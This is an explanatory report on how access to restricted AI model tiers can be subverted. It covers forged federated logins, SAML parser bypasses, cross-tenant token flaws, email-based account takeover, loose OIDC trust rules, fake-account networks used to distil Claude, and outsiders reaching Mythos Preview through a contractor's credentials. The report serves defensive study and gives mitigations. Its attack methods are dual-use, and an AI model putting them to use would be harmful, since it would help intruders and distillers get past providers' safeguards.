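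An attacker who obtains an organisation's signing key can still forge a federated login. *The 'Ghost' in the Database* (Mathew, 2026) describes an authorised test by Mandiant, a security company owned by Google. The client had replaced its signing certificate by hand, which left an outdated one in the configuration database. The testers recovered the active key from elsewhere on the server and forged an assertion for a top administrator. Microsoft's cloud accepted it and logged an ordinary federated sign-in.

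Mathew advises defenders to look for such a forgery by comparing the service's sign-ins with the identity provider's records to find a login that the identity provider never issued. This would be awkward for a bank and a model provider, since each holds only half of the evidence. The bank would need the model provider's login records, ideally within minutes.

Mathew's main fix is to keep the signing key in a hardware security module, a device that signs data without releasing the key. An intruder who controls the server may still be able to request signatures while they have access, but they can't steal the key and use it for months.

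A forged assertion could be especially damaging to an access tier because it can contain more than a name. The attacker could use it to claim that the user belongs to the bank's "red team" group and logged in with a hardware key. The forged login would then satisfy a rule that requires phishing-resistant login, because the model provider learns the login method from the assertion itself.

### One document, two readings

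Even if its key is safe, the bank depends on the model provider's software to read assertions correctly. SAML makes this hard because the signature covers the assertion only indirectly. The identity provider computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the assertion, then puts the hash in a separate block of the document and signs that block. The model provider's software must therefore check that the assertion matches the hash and that the signature covers the same hash.

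ruby-saml, a free library that many applications use for SAML logins, failed to connect these two checks. GitHub's *Sign in as anyone* traces the fault to its use of two parsers, the components that turn XML text into structured data. The library took some parts of the document from one parser and some from the other. Researchers found documents that the parsers read differently, so that the library verified a genuine signature over one hash and then compared a forged assertion with another. Each comparison succeeded, but the signature had no connection to the forged assertion.

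An attacker needed only one valid signature made with the organisation's key. Any employee receives one at login, so a junior clerk could have logged in as the head of security. In some cases the identity provider's public settings file also contained a suitable signature.

GitHub, which hosts software projects, was considering the library for its own logins and had invited selected researchers to attack a test system. One of them reported a working bypass on 4 November 2024. Eight days later, a GitHub researcher found another that worked despite the planned fixes for the first. Attackers could also exploit the flaw in GitLab, a competing service, and GitHub notified GitLab's security team.

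The fix took until 12 March 2025, partly because removing one parser would have broken software that relied on the library. NIST's *CVE-2025-25291* shows that the maintainers fixed both the current version and an older one, and that omniauth-saml, a component built on the library, needed its own updates. GitHub knew of no reliable way for a service to tell whether anyone had exploited the flaw.

A service can't easily avoid such risks by writing its own code. GitHub did that in 2014, and outside researchers later found a serious flaw in how its code handled encrypted assertions. According to GitHub, ruby-saml would have been safe from this attack even with two parsers if it had taken the hash from the block whose signature it had just verified. More generally, a service should use only information from the exact text that passed the check.

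### Access across the boundary between customers

Microsoft's login service for organisations, Entra ID (formerly Azure Active Directory), gives each customer a tenant, a separate area with its own users and rules. Login systems like this must prevent authority in one tenant from applying in another.

In July 2025 the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found that he could use a token from his own Microsoft test tenant to impersonate any user in another tenant, including its top administrators. *One Token to rule them all* (2025) explains that Microsoft's services used undocumented "actor tokens" to act on a user's behalf when they contacted each other. An old interface to the directory, the Azure AD Graph API, accepted these tokens without properly checking which tenant they came from. Mollema tested this only on tenants he was allowed to use, but he believes it would have worked on every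 tenant outside the separate national clouds.

The design of the tokens made the missing check more serious. They lasted 24 hours, and nobody could revoke them. A customer's access rules, such as a requirement to use a company laptop, didn't apply. Microsoft kept no log when it issued the tokens, and an intruder could read a victim's directory through the old interface without leaving a trace there. Changes to the directory usually left a trace, but it looked much like the work of a real administrator.

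Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July, and Microsoft fixed it worldwide three days later. In August, Microsoft restricted which applications could obtain actor tokens for the old interface. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), the flaw's entry in the CVE catalogue, gives it the maximum severity score of 10. Microsoft found no abuse in its internal records. Customers could do little to check this, because the interface didn't log reads.

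Microsoft said in its notice that customers did not need to do anything. SecurityWeek argued that this bland notice hid a far greater threat. The notice was accurate, but it gave a bank little reason to check its directory for changes made before the fix.

Such changes could remain after the flaw was fixed. An intruder with administrator rights in the bank's tenant could have created a user, added it to the group with access to the cybersecurity tier and logged in to the model provider normally. Because the assertion would have been genuine, even a perfect check at the model provider would have passed it.

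### Email addresses as account names

Although the OpenID Connect standard forbids it, many services identify users by email address, because an address is easy to read and links accounts that a person opened through different login buttons. In June 2023, Descope, a company that sells login software, showed that this was dangerous with Microsoft logins and called the problem nOAuth.

An administrator of any Entra tenant could enter any email address in a user's contact details. Microsoft didn't check that the user controlled the address before passing it to other services as a claim. If a service looked up accounts by email, an outsider with his own tenant could enter a victim's address and get into the victim's account. This worked even if the victim had no Microsoft account, provided the service automatically merged accounts with the same address.

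Descope tested hundreds of websites and applications and found that quite a few were vulnerable, including a design tool with millions of monthly users. Two companies that provide logins for other businesses also merged accounts without further checks, which exposed every customer that offered Microsoft login. Both fixed this within days.

Microsoft had already advised developers not to use email addresses as identifiers. After Descope's report, it strengthened the advice and added a token claim showing whether the address belongs to a domain the tenant has verified. It also stopped sending unverified addresses by default to applications registered after June 2023. Older applications could still receive them, and developers of new ones could turn the protection off.

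*nOAuth Abuse Alert* (2025), by Woodruff of the security company Semperis, reports that nine of 104 applications tested from Microsoft's catalogue were still vulnerable, including a personnel records system. Some of the nine applications' makers held security certifications, and some believed they had already fixed the fault. In late 2025 Woodruff tested 38 more applications and found two vulnerable. One of these had permission to send email for its users, so an attacker could use it to write to a victim's colleagues from the victim's real work address.

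Eleven out of 142 is about 8%, but that isn't a reliable estimate for all applications. In the first and larger round, Woodruff chose products that let anyone sign up without speaking to a salesperson, and these may differ from other applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft nOAuth Flaw Still Exposes SaaS Apps Two Years After Discovery* reported at least 15,000 vulnerable applications, but Woodruff later described any such total as guesswork.

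In December 2025 Microsoft rated the risk as moderate, while Semperis continued to call it severe, mainly because customers lack defences against it. If the bank's analyst has an account at a vulnerable service, her hardware key doesn't protect it, because the attacker logs in through his own tenant, not the bank's. The bank can only press the service to fix the fault or stop using the service.

### Domains that change hands

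A verified email address can still belong to the wrong person. Ayrey's *Millions of Accounts Vulnerable due to Google's OAuth Flaw* described in January 2025 what can happen when a failed start-up lets its domain expire. Anyone can buy the domain, set up a new Google account for it and recreate the former employees' addresses. The buyer can't read the employees' old email. But when the buyer uses "Sign in with Google" at another service, Google correctly confirms that the buyer controls the address, and the service may let the buyer into the former employee's account.

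Ayrey bought one such domain and got into old accounts at ChatGPT, Slack, Notion, Zoom and HR systems that held social security numbers. The ChatGPT accounts may have contained past conversations, but he doesn't describe their contents or say that any of these accounts had special permissions. His test came about a year before the cybersecurity tiers.

Ayrey found more than 100,000 domains of failed start-ups for sale. He assumed that each company had ten employees and that each employee used ten online services, and so estimated that more than ten million accounts were at risk. This is probably too high. He says that only half of start-ups use Google for email, which alone would halve the figure, and some services will have deleted the accounts.

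Google closed his report in October 2024 without a fix, then reopened it in December, after a security conference had accepted his talk, and paid him $1,337. Publicly, it put most of the responsibility on others, telling Candid.Technology (*Google OAuth flaw exposes millions to data breach risk*) that customers should close out their domains properly and that services should use the unique account identifier, the subject claim. Computing's *Vulnerability in Google's OAuth System exposes millions to risk* adds that Google considered the existing protection strong and appropriate.

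The disagreement is partly about whether services can rely on the subject claim. Ayrey quotes an engineer at a large technology company as saying that the claim changed in about 0.04% of Google logins there, affecting hundreds of users in a week. Ayrey concluded that services couldn't use it to identify people, and asked Google to add a permanent identifier for each user and another for each company's workspace. A comment in the tracker for the OpenID Foundation's *Core* standard supports Google's position, since the standard's working group had always told services they could treat the issuer and subject together as a durable identifier.

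If the engineer's figure is right, changed subject identifiers are a real nuisance for a service with millions of users. But a legitimate user who is locked out by a changed identifier can complain, whereas a reused email address lets in the wrong person, who won't report the mistake.

### Rules that accept any program

Programs that log in with a signed token from their platform, instead of a stored key, face a similar problem. GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs, uses the same issuer for all its customers' tokens. To let its own jobs into its Amazon cloud account, a company writes a rule for a role, a named set of permissions in that account. The rule should check the token's audience and its subject, which here identifies the job's project.

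Some companies leave out the subject condition. trackr.live's *The Missing sub Condition* explains that the issuer then proves only that the request comes from a GitHub job, which could be anyone's. A stranger who knows the role's name can use the role. Datadog Security Labs' *IAM role can be assumed by any GitHub Action* rates this configuration as high risk. The damage depends on what the role is allowed to do.

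A subject condition can also be too loose. The slides for *Abusing misconfigured OIDC authentication in cloud environments* (Insomni'Hack, 2024) show a condition with a wildcard after a company's name. If the bank accepted every project whose owner's name began with "examplebank", it would also accept "examplebank-tools", which anybody could register.

Datadog found more than 500 roles, across more than 275 Amazon accounts, that had a wildcard or no condition on the subject, according to trackr.live's *A Wildcard in Your OIDC Trust Policy Trusts Every Repo*. The count covers only roles found by searching public projects, so the real number may be much higher. Gebala (2026) dates the finding to early 2026, although the 2024 slides already describe a search for such roles.

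Amazon now refuses to create a role for GitHub jobs if the rule has no condition on the subject. Another copy of Gebala's guide dates this change to June 2025, while *The Missing sub Condition* puts it in early 2026. The change doesn't fix older roles, so their owners have to find and correct them.

In Anthropic's cyber programme, which also accepts GitHub tokens, a loose rule could let a stranger's job use the bank's access tier. Short-lived access tokens wouldn't help much, because the job could keep requesting new ones until someone corrected the rule.

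### A tier for "anyone at example.com"

Suppose a model provider approves a 40-person security company that uses Google for its logins. To save work, the provider opens its cybersecurity tier to "anyone at example.com" and looks up accounts by email address.

This covers the bookkeeper and the summer intern as well as the testers, which the provider may have accepted for convenience. The greater danger arises if the company fails and its domain expires. A stranger can then buy the domain, recreate a tester's address and sign in with Google. The provider gives him the tier and access to her old account, which may still hold prompts about weaknesses in clients' systems.

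The provider could instead identify each account by its issuer and subject. The stranger's new Google account has the same address as the tester's but a different subject, so he can't log in to the tester's account. But he can still get into the tier by creating a new account with any address at example.com, because the rule depends only on the domain.

The provider therefore has to attach the tier to approved people as well. It can do this in four steps.

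1. When it approves the company, it records which identity provider the company uses. With Microsoft, the issuer includes the tenant's own identifier, so a later buyer of the domain who set up a new tenant would have a different issuer. Google uses the same issuer for all its customers, which is why Ayrey wanted a workspace identifier.
2. The company names the people who should have the tier. At each person's first login, the provider confirms with the company that the right person has arrived and records the issuer and subject.
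3. At later logins, the provider looks up this pair and ignores the email address, except for sending messages.
4. If a known address arrives with an unknown subject, the provider treats the user as a stranger until someone at the company confirms the change through a separate channel.

The two methods give different results when circumstances change.

| Event | Tier and account tied to email | Tier and account tied to issuer and subject |
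|---|---|---|
| An outsider enters a tester's address in his own Microsoft tenant | He may get her account and tier | He is an unknown user |
| A stranger buys the expired domain | He gets her account and tier | He is an unknown user |
| The tester changes her name and address | She may lose access | She keeps it |
| The company deletes and recreates her login | She keeps access | She loses it until the company confirms her |
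| A thief steals the identity provider's signing key | He gets the tier | He gets the tier |
| The tester moves to the marketing department | She keeps the tier | She keeps the tier |

The stable identifier causes some extra work. According to a reply in *Can I trust the access token sub claim for identifying user?*, a thread on the login company Okta's developer forum, a user's subject identifier stays the same when their email address changes, but a recreated account gets a new one. When a company switches identity providers, the pair of issuer and subject changes for all its staff at once.

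For a restricted tier, the extra workload should be manageable. If approved users log in 5,000 times a week and the subject identifier changes in 0.04% of logins, the provider will have to recheck about two people a week. A provider that already reviews applications for a tier can do this by hand, although a social network couldn't for all its users. The provider must check these cases carefully, because an impostor could claim to be a tester whose identifier had changed.

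The last two rows of the table show the limits of the method. The issuer and subject show only that the identity provider treats this as the same account, not who is using it, whether that person still does security work, or whether an intruder has taken over the identity provider. If a competitor buys the company and keeps its login system running, every issuer-subject pair stays the same, but the competitor now controls the accounts. The model provider would learn of the sale only from the company or from outside sources. It can handle job changes by regularly asking the company to confirm its list.

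### Would separate passwords be safer?

Despite these failures, federated login is better for most users than a separate account and password for each service. Splunk's *A Golden SAML Journey* points out that without federation, staff would have to remember a password for every service and administrators would have to create all the accounts. People with many passwords tend to reuse them. When someone left, the employer would also have to remember to close each account, whereas federation lets it stop new logins in one place. GitHub similarly says that SAML lets companies extend their own access policies to its products and manage their members centrally.

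Separate passwords don't avoid the problem with expired domains. Ayrey warns that a domain's new owner can request a password reset and receive the message. Although he criticises Google's version of single sign-on, he recommends that start-ups turn off passwords and enforce single sign-on with a second factor.

The Storm-0558 case also offers some support for federation. After Microsoft blocked the stolen key, the group almost immediately tried phishing to get back into the same mailboxes. Phishing takes little effort and works against ordinary passwords every day, whereas forging a Microsoft token required a key that few groups could hope to steal. Once Microsoft understood the fault, central control let it close the hole in Entra ID for all its customers within three days, which would have been impossible if thousands of companies had needed to install an update.

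The argument for federated login is weaker for a small number of very powerful accounts. Federation makes break-ins rarer but can make a single one much larger, and a customer may have no way to detect it. A bank might reasonably accept that risk for its staff calendar. A model provider has more to lose if an attacker can use one stolen key to reach every tier open to the bank's staff.

The provider can keep federation and add a check that doesn't depend on the identity provider. For the strictest tiers, the provider could require each person to register a hardware key directly with it, as OpenAI already does for individual members of Daybreak. Someone with a forged assertion, a re-registered domain or another person's email address would lack the key. The employer could still remove people through its directory.

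This would also have to cover the enrolment of new keys. If anyone in the approved group could register a key at first login, an intruder who created a user in the bank's directory could enrol his own. Someone at the bank would need to approve each new key through a channel that the directory's administrators don't control. That's a modest amount of work for 75 red-team seats, but it would be hard to justify for every user of a general chatbot.

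## False identities and networks of accounts

Federated login works for people whom an employer or university already knows. Many of an AI company's customers have nobody to vouch for them and sign up with an email address and a payment card, so the company itself has to judge whether the details are real. A single false account does limited harm, because the company can cap its use and ban it. A network of thousands is much harder to deal with, because each account's activity can look like an ordinary customer's while one organisation collects the results.

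### Anthropic's February 2026 report

The best-documented networks were used for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) describes three Chinese laboratories distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Together they made over 16 million exchanges through approximately 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of nearly 700 per account, which a busy programmer might also reach through legitimate use.

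Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the laboratories used proxy services that resell access. A proxy operator opens accounts with false details, directly with Anthropic and on other companies' cloud platforms. Customers send their requests to the operator, which spreads them across the accounts and replaces any that Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers to make the distillation harder to spot.

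The prompts often looked harmless. One typical example told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. That prompt became suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronised patterns. Moonshot used several types of account, which made the connection between them less obvious.

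Anthropic found that fraudsters most often exploited educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up schemes, and it tightened verification for all three. Offering security researchers more access therefore also gives fraudsters a reason to pose as them.

### How strong is the attribution?

Anthropic said it had high confidence in all three attributions. It compared IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors. The metadata led to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic also compared the campaign's timing with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

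A match with named employees is stronger evidence than a match with a product calendar. Neither proves that a company's management ordered the work, although 13 million exchanges would be a lot for an employee's private project. Anthropic described this evidence but didn't publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check it.

None of the three laboratories had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic had itself paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading pirated books for training. OpenAI gave some support to Anthropic's account. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. But OpenAI competes with the same laboratories, so it isn't a neutral source.

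The White House made its own accusation in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but argued that distillation was widespread in both countries. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), a translation by a Georgetown University research centre, calls the statement the first direct Chinese government response to US accusations about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model.

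In September the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, issued an advisory with the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and listed the American models each had targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. CyberScoop reported that the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities, so the advisory may rest partly on the company's own evidence.

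China called the advisory unfounded but didn't answer the allegations against each company, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. The argument that everybody distils is a fair reply to the complaint about distillation, but it doesn't address the false accounts.

### Larger campaigns later in 2026

In June Anthropic told two US senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June (Kundu, 2026, *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*). According to Lawfare, Anthropic complained that this happened just weeks after the White House committed to fighting such campaigns.

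Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives a much larger figure for Alibaba over a partly overlapping period, so the two totals can't be added. It also covers several other companies.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 on the busiest day |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one proxy network |
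| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure given |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

At its peak, Alibaba made nearly three million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 per account. Moonshot's network once relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days, or only about six per account per day. A per-account usage limit might catch the first pattern but would miss the second.

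Moonshot's customers thought they were using Kimi, but Moonshot silently forwarded their prompts to Claude, showed them Claude's answers and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. One user, whom Anthropic judged likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance data about a single person. DeepSeek forwarded some of its customers' requests in the same way. Anthropic couldn't have identified the people who wrote these prompts by checking the account holder's passport.

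MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company with no obvious links to it. The service offered only Anthropic and OpenAI models. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Sign-up checks can't prevent such purchases, because a buyer of transcripts doesn't need an account.

Some of the biology users in the same report also hid behind resellers. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that served virologists, the operator regained access within days, and within weeks he was using consumer subscriptions registered to new identities. In another case, one account was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them used it to write a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus.

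Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which were not open to the public. That is encouraging for restricted tiers, though laboratories may have chosen easier targets. Zhipu, for example, gave up on the cyber abilities of the public Fable model because of its safeguards, and switched to Opus 4.6 and a model from another US company.

### What each identity check establishes

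Companies use several checks against false accounts, each of which settles a fairly narrow point.

| Check | What it establishes | How a network can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment details | The card issuer accepts the payment | Stolen cards, or virtual cards issued in bulk |
| Phone number | The user can receive a code at that number | More phone numbers |
| Government ID and live selfie | The applicant resembles the photo on a document that looks genuine | A convincing forgery, or a real person who passes the check and hands over the account |
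| Business registration | A company with these details exists | A shell company |
| Limit on reuse of an ID | One document can't support many accounts | More people and documents |

OpenAI lets customers use a phone number for verification up to three times, according to its *How many times can I use the same phone number*. Under that limit, a network of 24,000 accounts would need at least 8,000 numbers. If each account required a different person's ID, the network would need 24,000 IDs, real or forged. Stricter checks therefore make a large network considerably harder to build, even if they can't keep out a determined individual.

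When Persona asks for a live selfie, it compares the selfie with the photo on the ID. The check is meant to stop someone from holding up a stolen photo, but it doesn't show whether the user will keep control of the account.

A network can therefore pay real people to pass the ID check for it. Anthropic's cases show a busy trade in access, including accounts shared between strangers, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of those accounts had passed a check. The September advisory also described companies buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them across teams. Hiring people to show their faces is clearly practical, because a network of fake dating apps in Anthropic's September report paid gig workers to make the live video calls that its AI personas couldn't.

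Business registration checks have the same weakness, because a shell company is legally registered. OpenAI may ask for proof that the applicant is authorised to complete the check, which makes it harder to impersonate an established firm. But the owner of a shell company has that authority and can prove it.

### OpenAI's Verified Organization check

OpenAI introduced its Verified Organization check in April 2025. Singh reported in Business Standard that organisations would need it to use some of OpenAI's most advanced models. To be verified, an organisation needed someone to show a government ID from a supported country, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. Some organisations would not qualify. OpenAI had recently announced that it would remove the accounts of users in China and North Korea, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations*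 (2025).

ax Inc.'s *OpenAI API Organization Authentication*, a guide for developers, shows that applicants also had to agree to the processing of biometric information and complete a facial recognition check with Persona.

The 90-day limit slowed a network down, but the same ID could be used again once the 90 days had passed, so one person could verify four or five organisations in a year. A fraudster needed 100 IDs to verify 100 organisations at once, but could verify the same number in less than a year with 25.

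By August 2026 OpenAI had added business checks to its identity checks. *API Organization Verification* says that a product may require either or both, and that the business check can include a comparison with registration or tax records. The page no longer mentions 90 days. It says that an individual can verify only one account or organisation, and that further attempts may lead to blocked access. Read literally, this is much stricter than the old rule, and a consultant who runs two companies may need a colleague to verify the second.

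Users who fail OpenAI's check keep the access they already had. Anthropic has offered similar checks since April 2026 for certain features and as part of routine security reviews. It can also demand one when it suspects that someone is reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts whose users fail to verify their identity.

### Error rates and repeated attempts

Every such identity check rejects some honest people and accepts some impostors. The US General Services Administration tested five commercial products on 3,991 people and published the results in 2024. One product wrongly rejected about 10.5% of genuine applicants (±4.5 percentage points) and performed similarly across demographic groups. Another rejected Black people and people with darker skin more often than others.

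These figures measure the burden on honest users, not how many forged documents or people hired to take face checks would pass. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's help pages give a detection rate.

Even a very good catch rate is not enough against a network that can keep trying. Suppose a check catches each false application with probability 0.95, and the results are independent. If a network submits 100 applications, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

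> 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994, or about 99.4%

On average, five of the 100 succeed. At that rate, opening 24,000 accounts would take about 480,000 applications, which is a serious obstacle if each requires a different document. But five accounts may be enough for someone who only wants a restricted model's help with a cyberattack.

The results probably won't be independent. If the network makes all its documents with the same forgery software, the check may catch all of them or none. In the extreme case, there is a 95% chance that every application fails and a 5% chance that all 100 succeed. The average is still five, but the provider now faces a small risk of a large breach instead of a near-certain small one.

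People who run networks of accounts also learn from failed attempts. One laboratory sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different trick for extracting its reasoning, and then used the successful tricks in a larger campaign. A fraudster can test ID checks in the same way, so later applications may be more likely to pass.

### Linking accounts

A provider can make a large network easier to detect by looking for connections between its accounts. Suppose ten false applicants use the same payment card, and the provider rejects all ten if it catches any one of them. If each has a 5% chance of passing and the checks are independent, the probability that the whole group gets in is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. The probability would be far higher if the applicants shared a forgery method, because the checks would no longer be independent, but the provider could still reject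 the whole group after catching one applicant.

Providers can also link accounts after sign-up by comparing login times, IP addresses and prompts. Anthropic says it tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against them together. It did this with nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts in one pool, but Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so linked accounts may share a reseller rather than belong to a single laboratory.

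People who run these networks try to break these links with disposable email addresses, virtual cards and residential proxies, which route traffic through ordinary home connections. Providers can also link accounts by mistake, because thousands of students may share a university's IP address and a company may pay for many separate accounts with one card. A provider that banned everyone connected to a bad account would punish many innocent users, so it makes sense to require several kinds of evidence before acting.

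Stolen API keys make this harder, because the thief's requests come through a real customer's account. Banning the account stops the thief but also cuts off the customer.

### A proposal to make cloud companies identify customers

AI developers set most of these rules themselves. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a regulation requiring American cloud companies, which rent out computers for training and running models, to verify the identity of foreign customers and collect details such as names, addresses, payment methods, phone numbers and IP addresses. The companies would also have had to ensure that foreign resellers ran similar checks, and report foreign customers who trained large models that could assist cyberattacks.

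The duty on resellers is the most relevant part of the proposal, since a developer's checks achieve little if a reseller lets anybody in. But the proposal covered infrastructure on which customers run their own software, so it might not have applied to a service that only answers prompts. It would have been more useful against rented servers people use to hide their location. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, for example, a researcher studying bird flu reached Claude from an unsupported region through a virtual server in the United States.

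Cloud companies would have faced a similar problem to AI developers, because they can verify that a customer is a registered company without knowing who owns it or whom it serves. But the proposal called for information about a company's ultimate owners, which would have made a simple shell company riskier to use.

The department did not finish the rule before the administration changed. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that was the basis for the reports on AI training, but not the 2021 order that was the basis for the customer checks. The proposal appears to have made no progress since then. AI developers can still run their own checks, but the people running a network of accounts can look for the cloud company with the weakest ones.

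### Privacy, stored documents and exclusion

An ID check can connect a person's legal name to everything they ask a model. People discuss illnesses, legal trouble and political views with chatbots, and some have good reason to fear a government that might demand the records. Users without that fear may still dislike giving a passport and a face scan to a company they have never dealt with.

Anthropic replies that it asks for the minimum information needed, doesn't train models on it, and uses it only to confirm identity and meet its safety and legal obligations. Its contracts limit Persona and other fraud prevention partners to those purposes. It doesn't share the data for marketing, but it will respond to valid legal demands, so these promises address commercial misuse much better than they address fears that a government could obtain the data.

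Stored ID documents also attract thieves. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that a breach at an outside customer-service company might have exposed ID photos from about 70,000 users. People can't change their faces after a breach as they would a stolen password. Anthropic says that Persona encrypts the ID images it holds. Storing the images only with Persona means fewer copies exist, but Persona also works for OpenAI and many other companies, so a breach there could affect customers of all of them.

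Anthropic doesn't say on its help page how long Persona keeps the images, and refers readers to the company's privacy policy. Deleting the images soon after the check would reduce the damage from a breach, but would make appeals harder and leave less evidence for linking false accounts. Newer credentials may let people prove that they are real, or that they haven't already registered, while disclosing less about themselves.

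Both companies require a physical document, which excludes anyone without an accepted ID. Errors can also exclude people who have one. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a developer reported failing verification because a Taiwanese ID was in Chinese while the OpenAI account used an English name. The developer changed the account to match a passport, but the system didn't allow another attempt.

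A company described a similar problem in *Organization Verification Blocked after Identity Mismatch*. A staff member started the check, but the company's authorised representative supplied the ID. The system rejected the mismatch, and nobody at the company, including the representative, could restart the process. These individual complaints don't show how common the problem is.

OpenAI tells users that staff can't manually override an identity check result or give more details about a decision, though some users may get a retry or an appeal. This makes it harder for an impostor to talk support staff into approving an account. But an honest user who is locked out may be tempted to open a second account and try again, which the system treats as suspicious. Anthropic allows several attempts and offers a form for users who still can't pass, and a separate appeal for those it has banned.

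## Access through someone else's credentials

Someone who borrows or steals a genuine credential avoids the identity check that people opening false accounts have to get past, because the credential's owner has already passed it. In April 2026, a group of outsiders reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had reserved for Project Glasswing and a few other trusted users.

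### The Mythos Preview incident

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since. The report relied on one unnamed person and on documentation. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), the evidence included screenshots and a live demonstration.

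The forum was a Discord channel whose members hunt for information about unreleased models, partly with bots that search GitHub and other sites for details that developers have left exposed. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes Bloomberg's account. One person had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models, and so already had permission to use some of them and the evaluation software. The group guessed where the new model was from the format Anthropic used for its other models. A data breach at Mercor, an AI training start-up that works with several developers, had exposed details of that format.

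Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic's Mythos before CISA did* notes that the group needed no sophisticated exploit, and that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, reportedly didn't have the model at the time. The model's name had also leaked before the launch. Fortune first learned of the model from a publicly accessible database, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*.

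Anthropic confirmed much less, telling CBS News (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*) that it was looking into a report of unauthorised access from a vendor's environment and that it works with a small number of such vendors to develop its models.

| Point | Anthropic's statement | Bloomberg's source |
|---|---|---|
| Whether outsiders used the model | It was investigating a report that they had | They had used it since 7 April |
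| How they reached it | The report concerned a vendor's environment | A contractor's existing access and a guessed location |
| How far they got | It had found no breach beyond that environment | They also had other unreleased models |
| What they did with it | Not addressed | They built simple websites and sent no cybersecurity prompts |

The live demonstration makes the claim of access credible. The claim of harmless use is weaker because it comes from someone with a reason to make it. Gizmodo's *Some Unknown Group Is Reportedly Using Claude Mythos Without Permission* reconstructs the events with Bloomberg's source and the contractor as the same person. The source also said the group chose dull tasks partly to avoid detection, so Anthropic's failure to find a wider breach is only mildly reassuring.

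It is also unclear how the others got access through the contractor. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group used the contractor's credentials, and Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* describes the other users as the contractor's colleagues. Bloomberg's wording could also mean that the contractor stayed logged in and ran requests for friends. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the outcome of its investigation.

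### A login is not permission for every model

A request to a hosted model normally contains a credential and the model's name. The server should check that the credential is valid, and then that its holder may use that model. If the server skips the second check, anyone with a valid credential can use every model available through it, including unlisted ones.

*Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* (Underhill, 2026) quotes an expert, who was not involved in the investigation, as saying the group reportedly got in "by just changing a model name". If so, the second check was missing or too broad. The claim that the group also reached other unreleased models suggests the same.

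Alternatively, Anthropic may have given the vendor permission to evaluate Mythos Preview. The request would then have passed a check on the vendor, and only a check on the individual worker could have stopped it. A check on individual workers can fail when the vendor's platform forwards all their requests under one shared credential, because the developer then sees only the vendor. Techopedia's *Anthropic's Locked-Down Mythos Model Hit by Access Claim* cites unnamed people who linked the activity to an external development platform, not Anthropic's production API.

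The Next Web calls the incident a vendor security failure as much as a failure of model governance. That seems fair to both companies, although the developer has the stronger remedy because it operates the endpoint and can refuse a model to everyone it hasn't approved, while the vendor has to supervise all its workers.

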